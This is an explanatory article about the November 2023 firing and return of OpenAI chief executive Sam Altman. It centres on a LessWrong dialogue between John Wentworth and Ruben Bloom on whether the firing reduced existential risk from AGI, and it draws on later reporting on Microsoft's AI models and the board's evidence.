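# The 2023 LessWrong dialogue on whether Sam Altman's firing reduced existential risk

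## What had happened at OpenAI, and what was the dispute about?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He had the job back within five days. On 21 November, before his return, the internet forum LessWrong published *Dialogue on the Claim*, a written conversation in which two members debated whether the firing and the events just after it had, on balance, reduced existential risk from AGI. John Wentworth, who researches alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), thought they had, while Ruben Bloom, who helps run LessWrong, doubted it.

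Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, in this case from AI. OpenAI's stated purpose is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Many people on LessWrong think that building AGI carelessly could kill everyone, so they thought a boardroom fight at a leading AI company might change the likelihood of that happening.

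### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a journalist's account from the Monday of the crisis, its founders had also considered a government project and a venture-backed startup. They saw no way to get the government project going, and they did not want a single for-profit company to hold the superintelligence they hoped to create. Four years later they found that training large language models cost more than a nonprofit could raise, so they set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit to take money from private investors.

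The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of the whole structure and could hire and fire the chief executive. Its duty to the mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity came before investors' interests, and OpenAI warned investors in advance that it had no obligation to turn a profit. Microsoft invested $10 billion in cash and computing credits anyway, and held a minority stake with no seat on the board. By the autumn of 2023, OpenAI was preparing a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

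Six directors remained on OpenAI's board after three others left, including LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman in March 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman, who was its president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Part of the movement works on AI risk and funded research on it well before ChatGPT existed.

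Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. The board had six seats, so a majority was four, and the three outsiders reached it when Sutskever sided with them.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

Around noon on the Friday, San Francisco time, the board told Altman over a video call that he was fired. It announced the decision about half an hour later, saying that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no other reason and no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision a minute before the announcement. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had heard the night before and became interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the other board members had left out of the meeting, quit within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. One of them, Jakub Pachocki, had led the work on GPT-4,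 then OpenAI's best model.

Over the weekend, investors pushed hard for Altman's return. On Saturday, the press reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but a deadline passed without a deal. The two sides could not agree on who would replace the board or whether the outgoing directors would issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing.

Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday 19 November to negotiate in person. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acted as mediator, though Microsoft was reported to want Altman back and also tried to get a board seat for itself out of the talks. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, was planning to rehire Altman. The board approached Dario Amodei, who runs the rival AI company Anthropic, but he declined to discuss a deal that might have merged the two firms. That night the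 board named Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days.

Shear had spoken publicly in favour of slowing AI development, and he put his P(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, between 5% and 50%. But he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

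Nadella responded within hours, announcing early on Monday 20 November, Eastern time, that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, "together with colleagues", to lead a new advanced AI research team. Altman would be the team's chief executive. Nadella promised that they could keep their own identity and culture, as he said GitHub, LinkedIn and the games studio Mojang had done within Microsoft. He also said that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI.

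In a letter, staff then told the board to resign, appoint two new independent directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman. The signatories wrote that they might otherwise leave for the new Microsoft group, which they said had assured them of a job for every OpenAI employee. An early count on Monday had 505 signatures out of about 700 staff. By mid-afternoon, Platformer reported, more than 95 percent had signed. The count reached 745 out of 770. Murati's name was at the top, and Sutskever also signed. He had voted to fire Altman on Friday, but on Monday morning he posted that he deeply regretted his part in it.

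On the evening of 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced an agreement to bring Altman back as chief executive under a largely new board. He never took up the job at Microsoft.

### What the two speakers knew

The dialogue went up at 17:39 UTC on 21 November, which was Tuesday morning in California. So Wentworth and Bloom knew about the firing, the board's one-line reason, Shear's appointment, Nadella's announcement and the staff letter. The agreement had not yet been reached, and they did not know what evidence the board had against Altman, which Toner began to describe in public only in May 2024.

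Wentworth and Bloom both assumed that Altman was going to Microsoft, but they disagreed about what he would achieve there. Wentworth listed the move first among the main outcomes of the weekend and treated OpenAI's survival as an open question.

This was a reasonable reading of Monday's news, though not the only one. The staff's first demand was Altman's reinstatement, and they threatened to go to Microsoft if they did not get it. A reader commenting on *Dialogue on the Claim* pointed out that both speakers had left out the possibility of Altman's return, which users of the prediction market Manifold then put at 75%, though Bloom had warned near the start that the question would be easier to judge once more information came out.

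Wentworth described the people leaving OpenAI as its leaders most focused on racing to AGI and least focused on safety. He may well have been right, but the official explanations gave this little support. Shear had denied that a specific dispute over safety caused the firing. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had told staff on Saturday that the cause was a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, and had ruled out anything to do with the company's safety practices. Sutskever came closest to Wentworth's description when he told employees that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. These explanations don't settle whether the firing reduced existential risk, since a board can fire someone for reasons unrelated to AI risk and still change that risk.

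### The forum and the format

LessWrong is a forum for people interested in rationality, and it has become one of the main places where people argue about existential risk from AI. Its regulars overlap with the wider AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, forum writers and effective altruists who worry about that risk. Bloom calls this network "our cluster" and counts both himself and Wentworth in it. Both already accepted that AGI could be catastrophic and that slowing the race towards it would be good.

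Wentworth, who posts on the forum as johnswentworth, opened the conversation because people on and around LessWrong kept calling the weekend's events clearly bad. They looked clearly good to him, and he wanted to know what he was missing. Bloom, who posts as Ruby, joined LessWrong's team in 2019 after working as a data scientist and product manager, according to his bio on the site's staff page.

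Wentworth and Bloom used a format that LessWrong had opened to all its users only that autumn. *Announcing Dialogues* (2023) describes a dialogue as a space where a few invited people write to each other, unlike a post, which is a monologue, or a comment section, which is open to everyone. The participants share one editor, can see each other's replies as they are being written, and may draft an answer before the other person has finished. They can also add to the text after publishing it. The result reads more like a transcript than an essay. Wentworth and Bloom wrote theirs in a couple of hours, with several threads running at once, and at one point Wentworth returns to a question about the board's mistakes that he had forgotten to answer.

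The format also suits the forum's habit of looking for cruxes, which are points that would change your conclusion if you changed your mind about them. Before they stopped, Bloom and Wentworth agreed that one major crux was how productive the former OpenAI people would be at Microsoft. Bloom thought the board's conduct was another, but Wentworth said it would not change his answer.

### The poll

The same claim had also appeared, almost word for word, in a reader poll, Ben Pace's *Vote on worthwhile OpenAI topics to discuss* (2023). Pace wrote that he and a colleague named Jacob wanted to help people understand the OpenAI situation and to find good topics for discussion. Readers could add statements, upvote those they wanted debated, and separately mark whether they agreed with them. One statement was that the board's ousting of its chief executive had "on net reduced existential risk from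 AGI".

Most people who took a side on the claim disagreed with it. A commenter on the dialogue counted 31 voters against it, and tagged three people besides Wentworth who had agreed, to ask for their reasons. (Pace was not one of the two speakers, but he later argued at length in the comments about how the board had behaved.) The count shows that Wentworth was defending a minority view among the readers who voted. It is weak evidence about anything else, because the voters chose whether to take part, they were judging events that were still unfolding, and some of the poll's users were uneasy about declaring positions when so few facts were known.

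They also may not all have been voting on the same thing. Saying that the firing reduced risk "on net" compares it with some alternative, and the poll statement did not name one. One of the three who had agreed later raised this problem. He had been comparing the board's action with a board that had "completely checked out", and he thought it a mistake to compare it with a board that did its job masterfully. Someone who made the second comparison could accept every fact he relied on and still vote the other way. Wentworth seems to have been comparing the firing with OpenAI carrying on under Altman as before, although he never says so explicitly.

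The claim in the dialogue's title covers both the firing and "shortly-subsequent events", so it is about how things turned out. Whether the directors were right to act, given what they knew on the Friday, is a separate question, and a person could think the decision was justified but the outcome was bad, or the reverse.

Wentworth expected the move to Microsoft to slow Altman's group and weaken race dynamics, the pressure on AI developers to move faster and take less care because rivals might get ahead. Bloom expected the group to keep its pace, with more money and less restraint. Bloom also feared that the board had made everyone who warns about AI risk look untrustworthy or inept. Wentworth accepted that this was a real harm but thought it far too small to outweigh the benefit of a slower race. The poll's voters and the dialogue's commenters also disputed who controlled OpenAI, since the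 board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive but seemed, by that Monday, unable to enforce the dismissal.

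## Would a move to Microsoft have slowed the race to AGI?

Wentworth's case for the firing depended on a prediction about working life at Microsoft, which Bloom disputed. Altman went back to OpenAI instead, so there is only indirect evidence about who was right. Wentworth's model was marked down in a note added at the end of the dialogue 36 hours after it took place.

### Wentworth's argument

In *Dialogue on the Claim*, Wentworth argued that a move to Microsoft would slow the race to AGI. Altman and the other leaders most focused on racing would go there, and many employees with the same priorities would follow. Wentworth expected the group to become far less productive at Microsoft, which he described as a bureaucracy "where dynamic orgs/founders/researchers go to die". If OpenAI survived without them, it would push less on capabilities (what AI systems can do) and work more on safety.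 If it closed, many people who wanted to race would be working somewhere slower, which Wentworth also considered good. Either way, the lab that had arguably been leading would drop out of the race, lengthening timelines (forecasts of when AGI will arrive) and weakening race dynamics. Wentworth thought corporate governance could hardly do more than this to reduce existential risk.

He offered this as his median expectation, without claiming to be sure. He also reasoned that people who want to speed up AGI will always work somewhere, and Microsoft was on his shortlist of places for them. He could think of only one better place, a defence contractor, which would be at least as bureaucratic and would keep all their work secret.

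The weak point in Wentworth's argument is that it needed the racers to leave OpenAI and the safety-minded staff to stay. Nearly all the staff, including Sutskever, had signed the staff letter, and if they had all gone to Microsoft, OpenAI would have had hardly anyone left to refocus on safety. One commenter expected its "superalignment" project, which aimed to control AI much smarter than people, to slow dramatically at best. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on Microsoft's bureaucracy slowing the racers down.

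### Would Microsoft have held Altman's group back?

Bloom thought Altman was competent enough to get past Microsoft's bureaucracy, and might end up running much of the company. Microsoft would have to treat him well because he could take his followers elsewhere. He would also get more resources than at OpenAI, with less effort than raising money from investors and with fewer restrictions.

Wentworth replied that Altman had worked at start-ups and a venture capital firm and, as far as he knew, had never spent much time in a big bureaucratic company. His impression, which he held with low confidence, was that Altman was better at charming people than at managing technical work. A commenter called the idea of Altman running Microsoft "a bit magical", since control there would belong to whoever had the votes and the computing power, and Altman would have neither. Someone else answered that if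 Altman could lead an exodus from OpenAI to Microsoft, he could lead another out of Microsoft. That seems right about his bargaining power, but winning good terms from Microsoft wouldn't guarantee that the research went well.

Bloom and Wentworth then argued about precedents. Wentworth found it hilarious that Nadella had cited LinkedIn. In Wentworth's view, LinkedIn peaked just before Microsoft bought it, and Microsoft then took money out of it without improving it. Bloom conceded the point and offered Facebook's purchase of Instagram and Disney's purchase of Pixar instead. Wentworth granted Pixar, called Instagram debatable, and pointed out that Microsoft had bought neither.

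Wentworth did not discuss GitHub, the code-hosting company that Nadella had also cited, but a GitHub employee who worked on Copilot, its AI coding assistant, did so in the comments. The employee reported that GitHub still used Slack, Zoom and Google's office software, worked mostly remotely, and had much less bureaucracy than the rest of Microsoft, though its independence had shrunk somewhat over the years. The employee added that the Copilot team was more exposed to Microsoft than most, and at worst had to "jump through some hoops for compute resources". The employee expected a group from OpenAI to keep almost all of its culture.

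This is the best first-hand testimony in the thread, and it counts against the idea that Microsoft stifles everything it buys. The remark about compute should still make Bloom hesitate. A software company can tolerate such obstacles to getting compute, but a lab that trains the largest models constantly needs huge amounts of it. However, Microsoft would hardly have hired Altman only to make him wait for it.

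DeepMind, Google's AI lab, is probably a better precedent than any of these. As one commenter noted, it was already "in the belly of Big Tech", yet it was still one of the leading labs. So a giant company can at least house a serious AGI project.

Another commenter thought Microsoft would slow the work even if the company was effective. It was already putting AI assistants into dozens of its products, and existing models were good enough to earn plenty of money, so it might prefer selling them to exploring new capabilities. This seems more plausible than talented researchers simply becoming less effective there, though a company can sell existing models while exploring new capabilities.

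A sceptic of Wentworth's view pointed out that Altman knew Microsoft well and had still accepted its offer, when he could easily have raised money for his own company. The sceptic reasoned that the move could be good news only if Altman had made a big mistake. Someone replied that Altman might care more about power than about building AGI, and so might accept a slower lab. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, which makes the Microsoft job look more like a fallback than a considered choice.

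### Would a weaker OpenAI have meant a slower race?

Even if Wentworth was right about productivity, Bloom doubted that the move would ease the race, an idea that seemed "crazy" to him. He saw OpenAI as racing hard but with some people urging restraint, such as Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the superalignment team. He expected Microsoft to be less cautious, more interested in profit, and less influenced by such people. Microsoft also had the cash to make its own chips, for example. Google might feel more threatened by a Microsoft with its own AI division, and the two giants would then each be putting billions into a race.

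Wentworth answered that it doesn't matter how hard a lab thinks it is racing if it has no chance of leading. He thought Facebook's AI lab was already in that position and expected Microsoft to be there within a year. He also thought too many things would have to happen together for Google to speed up in response.

Later reporting suggests that news of a rival's unreleased product can be enough to make a leading lab speed up. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. This is one case, and Anthropic was a close rival, which Wentworth thought Microsoft would not be.

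A commenter made a stronger objection to Wentworth's dismissal of the labs behind the leaders. The commenter estimated that Facebook was one to two years behind the leaders and not falling further back. If Facebook is reckless, the leaders can pause for safety for only that long before it catches up. If Facebook is 18 months behind, and Altman's group at Microsoft is equally reckless but only nine months behind, the longest useful pause drops from 18 months to nine.

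The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that OpenAI would have joined the pause if it had stayed intact. If OpenAI under Altman would have raced on regardless, the other leaders had no time to pause, and a group that fell nine months behind would have given them nine months to do so. The objection therefore depends on Bloom's point about restraint inside OpenAI. The commenter also suspected that Wentworth cared less about pauses because he expected his own research to solve alignment and the leading lab to need little time to adopt the solution. Someone who believes that wants AGI to arrive later but has less use for a long pause at the end.

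Another commenter thought splitting OpenAI would shorten timelines. The commenter argued that any company with enough cash could buy computing power, but GPT-4 was still the best model months after its release, so OpenAI probably knew things that others didn't. If its staff scattered, more people would get that knowledge, some of them perhaps at less scrupulous companies. OpenAI's lead would also shrink, leaving it less time to make its systems safe. The commenter considered the reply that OpenAI's success might depend on keeping its people together, but thought they would mostly stay together anyway, and that Microsoft would then learn what they knew.

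Other readers disputed the premise. One argued that GPT-4 had used more training compute than any other model, which alone could explain why it was the best. Another noted that Falcon-180B, an openly available model, was nowhere near as good as Anthropic's Claude 2, although the research group Epoch estimated that the two had used about the same amount of compute. One of the poll's three supporters of Wentworth's claim said his view depended on most employees not knowing any large secrets about capabilities.

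OpenAI's knowledge spread even though the company didn't split. Fortune (2024) described a series of senior departures within a year of Altman's return, including Sutskever's. Murati left in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab. According to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*, the lab raised $2 billion, then three early members returned to OpenAI and five left for Meta. A break-up in 2023 would have spread the knowledge sooner and perhaps more widely.

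The longest exchange on the race was about whether the market would replace a lost lab. One commenter argued that the firing sped things up whatever happened at Microsoft. If Altman's group thrived there, it would build powerful models. If the group stalled, a start-up would hire the former OpenAI staff and take over the business after a brief delay, possibly with no safety culture beyond the legal minimum.

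A reader who had more sympathy for Wentworth doubted that replacement would be so quick. This reader argued that the leading labs existed because their founders had beliefs about AGI, and that ordinary commercial companies would sell large language models without knowing what racing to AGI involved. The reader cited Facebook's lab, which was lagging, as an example of what profit motives produce. The first commenter answered with a rough calculation. OpenAI's revenue was about $1.3 billion a year, so a 10 percent profit margin would bring in $130 million, a 13 percent return on the $1 billion or so that GPT-4 might have cost. But the margin was an assumption, and the commenter later agreed that OpenAI probably lost money on each user.

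A third participant made what seems the better case for replacement. Language models become more useful as they get better at keeping track of large tasks and completing them, and improving that ability is hard to distinguish from working towards AGI. A company could therefore do this work for profit alone. Investors did come to see profit in it, and by June 2026 OpenAI was aiming to go public at around $1 trillion, BNN Bloomberg reported. This doesn't show that they would have funded a replacement in 2023, when the business was far less proven, but it makes it harder to believe that OpenAI's place at the front would have stayed empty for long.

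### What Microsoft and OpenAI did instead

Microsoft did hire the leaders of another AI start-up, Inflection, which had trained its own language models. Mustafa Suleyman and others joined in March 2024 to run a new consumer AI unit, but for a long time they produced little at the frontier. VentureBeat reported the first models from Suleyman's "superintelligence" team only in April 2026, and they were for transcription, voice and images.

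Microsoft's slow start is almost no evidence for or against Wentworth's claim about bureaucracy, because the company's contract with OpenAI had also held it back. According to Fortune (2025), the deal had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and had capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Those limits ended only in late 2025, when Suleyman announced the new team.

If the same terms already applied in November 2023, they would have covered Altman's group at Microsoft too, unless OpenAI had waived them or become too weak to enforce them. Neither Bloom nor Wentworth mentioned this problem, which might have been a better reason to expect a slowdown than the one Wentworth gave.

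Microsoft moved fast once the limits were gone. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced seven in-house models in June 2026. According to Microsoft, one of them, MAI-Thinking-1, beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind tests and matched Claude Opus 4.6 on coding (Tech Times, *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less*, 2026). In October, Suleyman told staff that a new base model, the raw model from which finished products are made, was better than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power.

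A public comparison followed in November. Jakub Pachocki had resigned from OpenAI on the day of the firing and might well have ended up at Microsoft, but by then he was OpenAI's chief scientist. He proposed that labs report how well their models predict text and agree on limits that they wouldn't cross until safety monitoring caught up. The measure was log-perplexity, on which a lower score is better. On OpenAI's test, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's model. Suleyman now put it only "in the same ballpark" as the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

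About a year after the limits ended, Microsoft was close to the front, though still behind OpenAI's best. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers stop being productive at Microsoft, and it moderately favours Bloom's view. Still, Microsoft's record is a poor guide to how Altman's group would have done. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reported that Ali Farhadi had taken over the superintelligence team by August 2026, so its results aren't simply the work of the people from Inflection. Microsoft also had privileged technical information about OpenAI's models, which Suleyman used for his October comparison, according to *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. And three years of progress across the field had made strong models easier to build.

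Bloom ended by predicting that Microsoft would produce new GPT versions and capabilities at least as fast as OpenAI had. Nobody can test this, because most of the people who made GPT-4 stayed at OpenAI and built its successors there. OpenAI was still one of the leading labs in late 2026, so if a move to Microsoft had crippled the team, it would have removed a competitor that stayed near the front for at least three more years. That makes the benefit Wentworth hoped for look larger. But Anthropic also stayed near the front, and there's no way to tell how much later AGI would have come with one fewer leading lab.

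Someone added a related prediction to Ben Pace's poll, that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI would have the best language model in a year. The prediction didn't define "best", so it was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong in November 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview was unusually good at mathematics and other step-by-step reasoning, while many programmers preferred Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Either outcome would have been little evidence for or against Wentworth's argument, since the disruption he expected had lasted less than a week.

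Murati has given the strongest evidence that OpenAI might not have lasted. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, she testified that it had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. In June she said that the company would have "imploded" without her involvement, according to The Next Web. Her involvement was largely an effort to get Altman back, so 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) took her to mean that OpenAI would probably have broken up if he hadn't returned.

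Murati's account deserves weight because she saw the crisis from the inside, and it fits Wentworth's view that OpenAI's survival was uncertain. But she was also defending her own part in it. Toner, the former director, testified that Murati had been watching which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. If that's right, the danger of a break-up came partly from Murati's own choices. Even if OpenAI had collapsed completely, that would not have settled the dispute with Bloom, because the same researchers might have carried on together at Microsoft.

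## Did the way the board acted do harm of its own?

Bloom had another reason to doubt that the firing had reduced existential risk, which would have applied even if Microsoft had stifled Altman's group. He thought outsiders might see the board as representing everyone who worries about AI. If the board had behaved badly, outsiders might stop trusting any of those people, which could do much more damage than Sam Bankman-Fried did.

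Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been effective altruism's best-known donor. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud less than three weeks before the dialogue.

### Could a bad reputation raise existential risk?

Wentworth thought the Bankman-Fried affair showed that damage to a group's reputation matters little. In *Dialogue on the Claim*, he recalled that effective altruists had worried constantly about their reputation after FTX fell, and that a year later it "just wasn't that bad". He thought a group's reputation eventually comes to roughly reflect what the group is really like. He also warned Bloom that people are especially bad at judging how much their own group's loss of status matters. But he thought the board had made one obvious, avoidable mistake by keeping its reasons secret.

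Bloom answered that the damage from FTX might be real but hard to see. He gave the example of Jason Matheny, who had worked in the White House and now ran the RAND Corporation, a think tank. If Matheny had sought those jobs after FTX's collapse, a known link to effective altruism might have hurt his chances. Bloom is right that a shortage of angry posts proves little, since nobody announces that they passed over a candidate for this reason, but that also means nobody can measure the damage.

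As the conversation went on, Bloom worried less about the board's integrity and more about its competence. The whole effort seemed naive to him, and he feared people would conclude that his community didn't know what it was doing.

Some readers shared his fear. One thought that thousands of people in technology had just become hostile to AI safety, and that much of Silicon Valley would now dismiss any proposal made in its name. This reader thought the board could have avoided that by letting Altman leave with a face-saving excuse. Someone replied that Altman would never have agreed.

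Another reader was more hopeful, because most people neither know nor care what effective altruism is. The board had made no specific accusation to argue about, so the press had to present the story as a conflict between profit and safety. Many people might be thinking about that conflict for the first time. If so, the silence that Wentworth called a mistake may have helped with the general public while doing harm within the industry.

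### Bloom's story

Wentworth asked how a bad reputation could possibly outweigh a slower race. He asked Bloom for an overly specific story with made-up details, expecting that telling it would show Bloom how unlikely it was.

In Bloom's story, Wentworth and some like-minded researchers make a discovery that is crucial for alignment. It changes how developers ought to train and test their models, and which policies governments should adopt, but it doesn't help anyone build more profitable AI. The researchers approach people who used to work at OpenAI. Jan Leike is convinced but annoyed, because he feels burned by the firing. Sutskever is sympathetic, but he works among people who distrust the "doomers" who tried to remove Altman without explaining why. Others take the discovery to Washington and to the British government's AI taskforce, where some officials fear the association, especially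 as Toner had been involved. Most people never judge the research on its merits. They have seen the community show poor political judgement, so they doubt its judgement about AI too. If the safer method also costs more, they have an easy excuse to ignore it.

This is a better argument than Wentworth expected. He hoped to reduce existential risk through research, which helps only if the people building AI use it, so he should care a good deal about whether they will listen. But the harm occurs only if researchers make the discovery, the labs reject it because of who brings it, and those labs would have accepted it if the board had left Altman alone. A lab that believed the discovery would save it from disaster would also have a strong reason to overlook an old grudge.

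Wentworth then asked how much the weekend had raised the chance that something like this would make the difference between doom and survival. Bloom declined to give a number because he didn't think he could do so honestly. He did say that his overall P(doom) felt higher by a factor of between one and two, but that he hadn't separated what he had learned about the world from what the board had made worse.

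That caveat makes a big difference. Suppose someone's P(doom) rose from 20% to 30%, and seven of those ten points came from discovering that OpenAI's board couldn't control its chief executive. That weakness existed before the firing, so only the other three points could count as harm. One commenter thought many people were confusing the discovery of existing risk with new harm, because Altman had always been a skilled seeker of power and the weekend had merely made this obvious. Bloom's factor may also include his fear that Altman would race faster at Microsoft, so we can't use it to estimate the reputational damage.

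### Did the board owe Altman a warning?

Ben Pace didn't try to weigh these effects. He wrote in the comments that the firing looked dishonourable to him, "so I oppose it regardless of the sign of the effect".

When someone asked what an honourable firing would look like, Pace sketched two. In the first, the board shows Altman a list of five documented cases in which he gave the board a clear impression and then did something else. It tells him that he will leave in three months, lets him announce his departure and help choose a successor, and shows the list to any employee who asks. In the second, the board thinks he is putting sales ahead of control over the technology. It tells him to slow the company's growth and keep it out of the newspapers for a year, or lose his job.

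Lukas Gloor, another commenter, objected that a warning would only help a deceptive person prepare. Gloor argued that Altman had just shown how much support he could gather, and that three months would give him time to gather more. Gloor thought people owe a warning to anyone they have chosen to trust closely, but doubted that the directors had ever had the chance to decide whether to trust Altman that closely.

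The exchange became heated, partly because of a misunderstanding. Gloor had written that only effective altruists would think of cooperating with someone they were convinced was deceptive. He meant this as a criticism of the movement's naivety, but Pace took it as a boast about the movement's decency and replied "Shame on you".

More fundamentally, Pace argued that honour is worth little if it depends on your opinion of the other person. He imagined a board that had come to see its chief executive as a "lizard", completely selfish and without honour (he stressed that he didn't think this of Altman). He argued that even this board shouldn't lie to its chief executive or break its agreements with him, because otherwise everyone's honour would weaken whenever they began to doubt someone else's. Pace also thought the directors had implicitly agreed, by taking their seats, not to treat Altman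 as they later did.

Gloor thought this overlooked that wrongly accusing someone is unfair to one person, while leaving a reckless person in charge of a dangerous technology could harm a great many. To guard against self-deception, though, Gloor wanted a board to be much surer before acting without warning than a simple weighing of harms and benefits would require. For example, it should have conclusive evidence of something extreme or ask other people whether they agree. Gloor also wanted the board to explain itself afterwards.

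A third commenter argued that deception cancels an agreement, so if Altman had knowingly exploited the board's trust, the board no longer owed him the treatment it had promised to an honest partner. The commenter added that OpenAI had said publicly that safety came before profit and had built its board to enforce this, so keeping the board's trust was part of the chief executive's job from the start. Pace agreed that you needn't deliver your half of a trade if the other side doesn't deliver theirs. With other commitments, he preferred to keep his word and punish the other person in some other way.

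The third commenter's reading has some support. The essayist Gwern, writing under Salter's *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that Altman had designed the board himself and had said that it "should be able to fire me". So Altman could hardly complain that the board had this power, but that doesn't settle Pace's complaint, which was about how the board used it.

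The events of the weekend weaken both Gloor's case and Pace's. Altman had no warning, but he kept the support of the employees and investors who gave him his power, and nearly all the staff were behind him by Monday. But he might have used three months' notice to remove his critics from the board before they could act. The New Yorker reported in December 2023 that he had already approached directors one by one about replacing Toner, and that some thought he had misrepresented their views to each other.

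Pace later suggested a more practical plan, which was to vote Altman off the board, tell the staff that an investigation was under way, and decide about his job afterwards. The four directors had the votes for this. It would have kept him from outvoting them without requiring them to condemn him before checking the facts. He could still have rallied the staff, but the board's decision would have been much easier to defend.

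### How much success is honour worth?

One reader asked Pace how large a drop in the chance of removing Altman would be too much to accept for the sake of acting honourably. The reader suggested that if no drop was too large, Pace was treating honour as sacred.

Pace declined to name a percentage. He said the choice was between two strategies: always keeping implicit agreements, or breaking them only when the stakes are high. He argued that people will more willingly work with someone who always keeps them, and will trust that person with more responsibility. They would have little reason to do so if the person reconsidered whether to keep agreements in the middle of every crisis. Pace allowed that serving on OpenAI's board might be the most important thing a director ever did, and so might justify a different strategy, but he said the director should work that out before joining and behave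 in a way that lets others see it.

This is a good answer to the charge that Pace was ignoring consequences, since he was counting the consequences of being a certain kind of person. But it doesn't fully answer Gloor, who pointed out that a director could also announce in advance a policy of "no surprise attacks, except with overwhelming evidence and outside advice." Gloor offered to tell any chief executive exactly when to expect a warning and when not to.

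In the same Effective Altruism Forum thread, Wei Dai wondered whether the movement should get better at politics or do less of it and act more on principle. Dai thought the directors could have started much earlier, for example by asking Altman why he had given them power over him, seeking stronger safeguards while he was still friendly, and taking advice from experts in corporate politics. Gwern thought the directors had been in a weak position throughout. Altman had given them their power voluntarily, which made it hard for them to believe that he now wanted it back.

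### What grounds did the board have?

Pace assumed that the directors had nothing in writing. He wrote that they claimed to have investigated thoroughly but had produced no written results and couldn't give Shear any written evidence. He thought that if they couldn't show anything to anyone, they should have fired Altman, appointed a new board and resigned.

The independent directors had a 52-page memo about Altman. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written it at their request. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he thought Altman should lose his job. He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, using a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would find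 a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

So Pace was wrong about the evidence but largely right about the investigation. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever hadn't checked her claims with the people they concerned, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about OpenAI's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever never asked Kwon, and he testified that he still didn't know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process that led to the firing rushed and blamed this on the board's inexperience.

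Sutskever told the court in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had also discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". He said in the deposition that he hadn't acted sooner because too many directors were friendly with Altman. The directors therefore rushed a decision that one of them had been considering for at least a year, which makes the lack of checking harder to excuse.

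Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. At the trial two years later, she described "a pattern of behavior" and said there had been no single cause. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

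Others had also put their complaints in writing. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the magazine had drawn on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. The magazine's reporters described them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Complaints from several senior people over several years are harder to dismiss than one memo built on one person's screenshots. However, both men went on to run companies that compete with OpenAI.

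The main evidence on Altman's side is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board summarised in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that the old board had been entitled to fire Altman but that his conduct hadn't required it. It also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond, which was almost exactly Pace's complaint.

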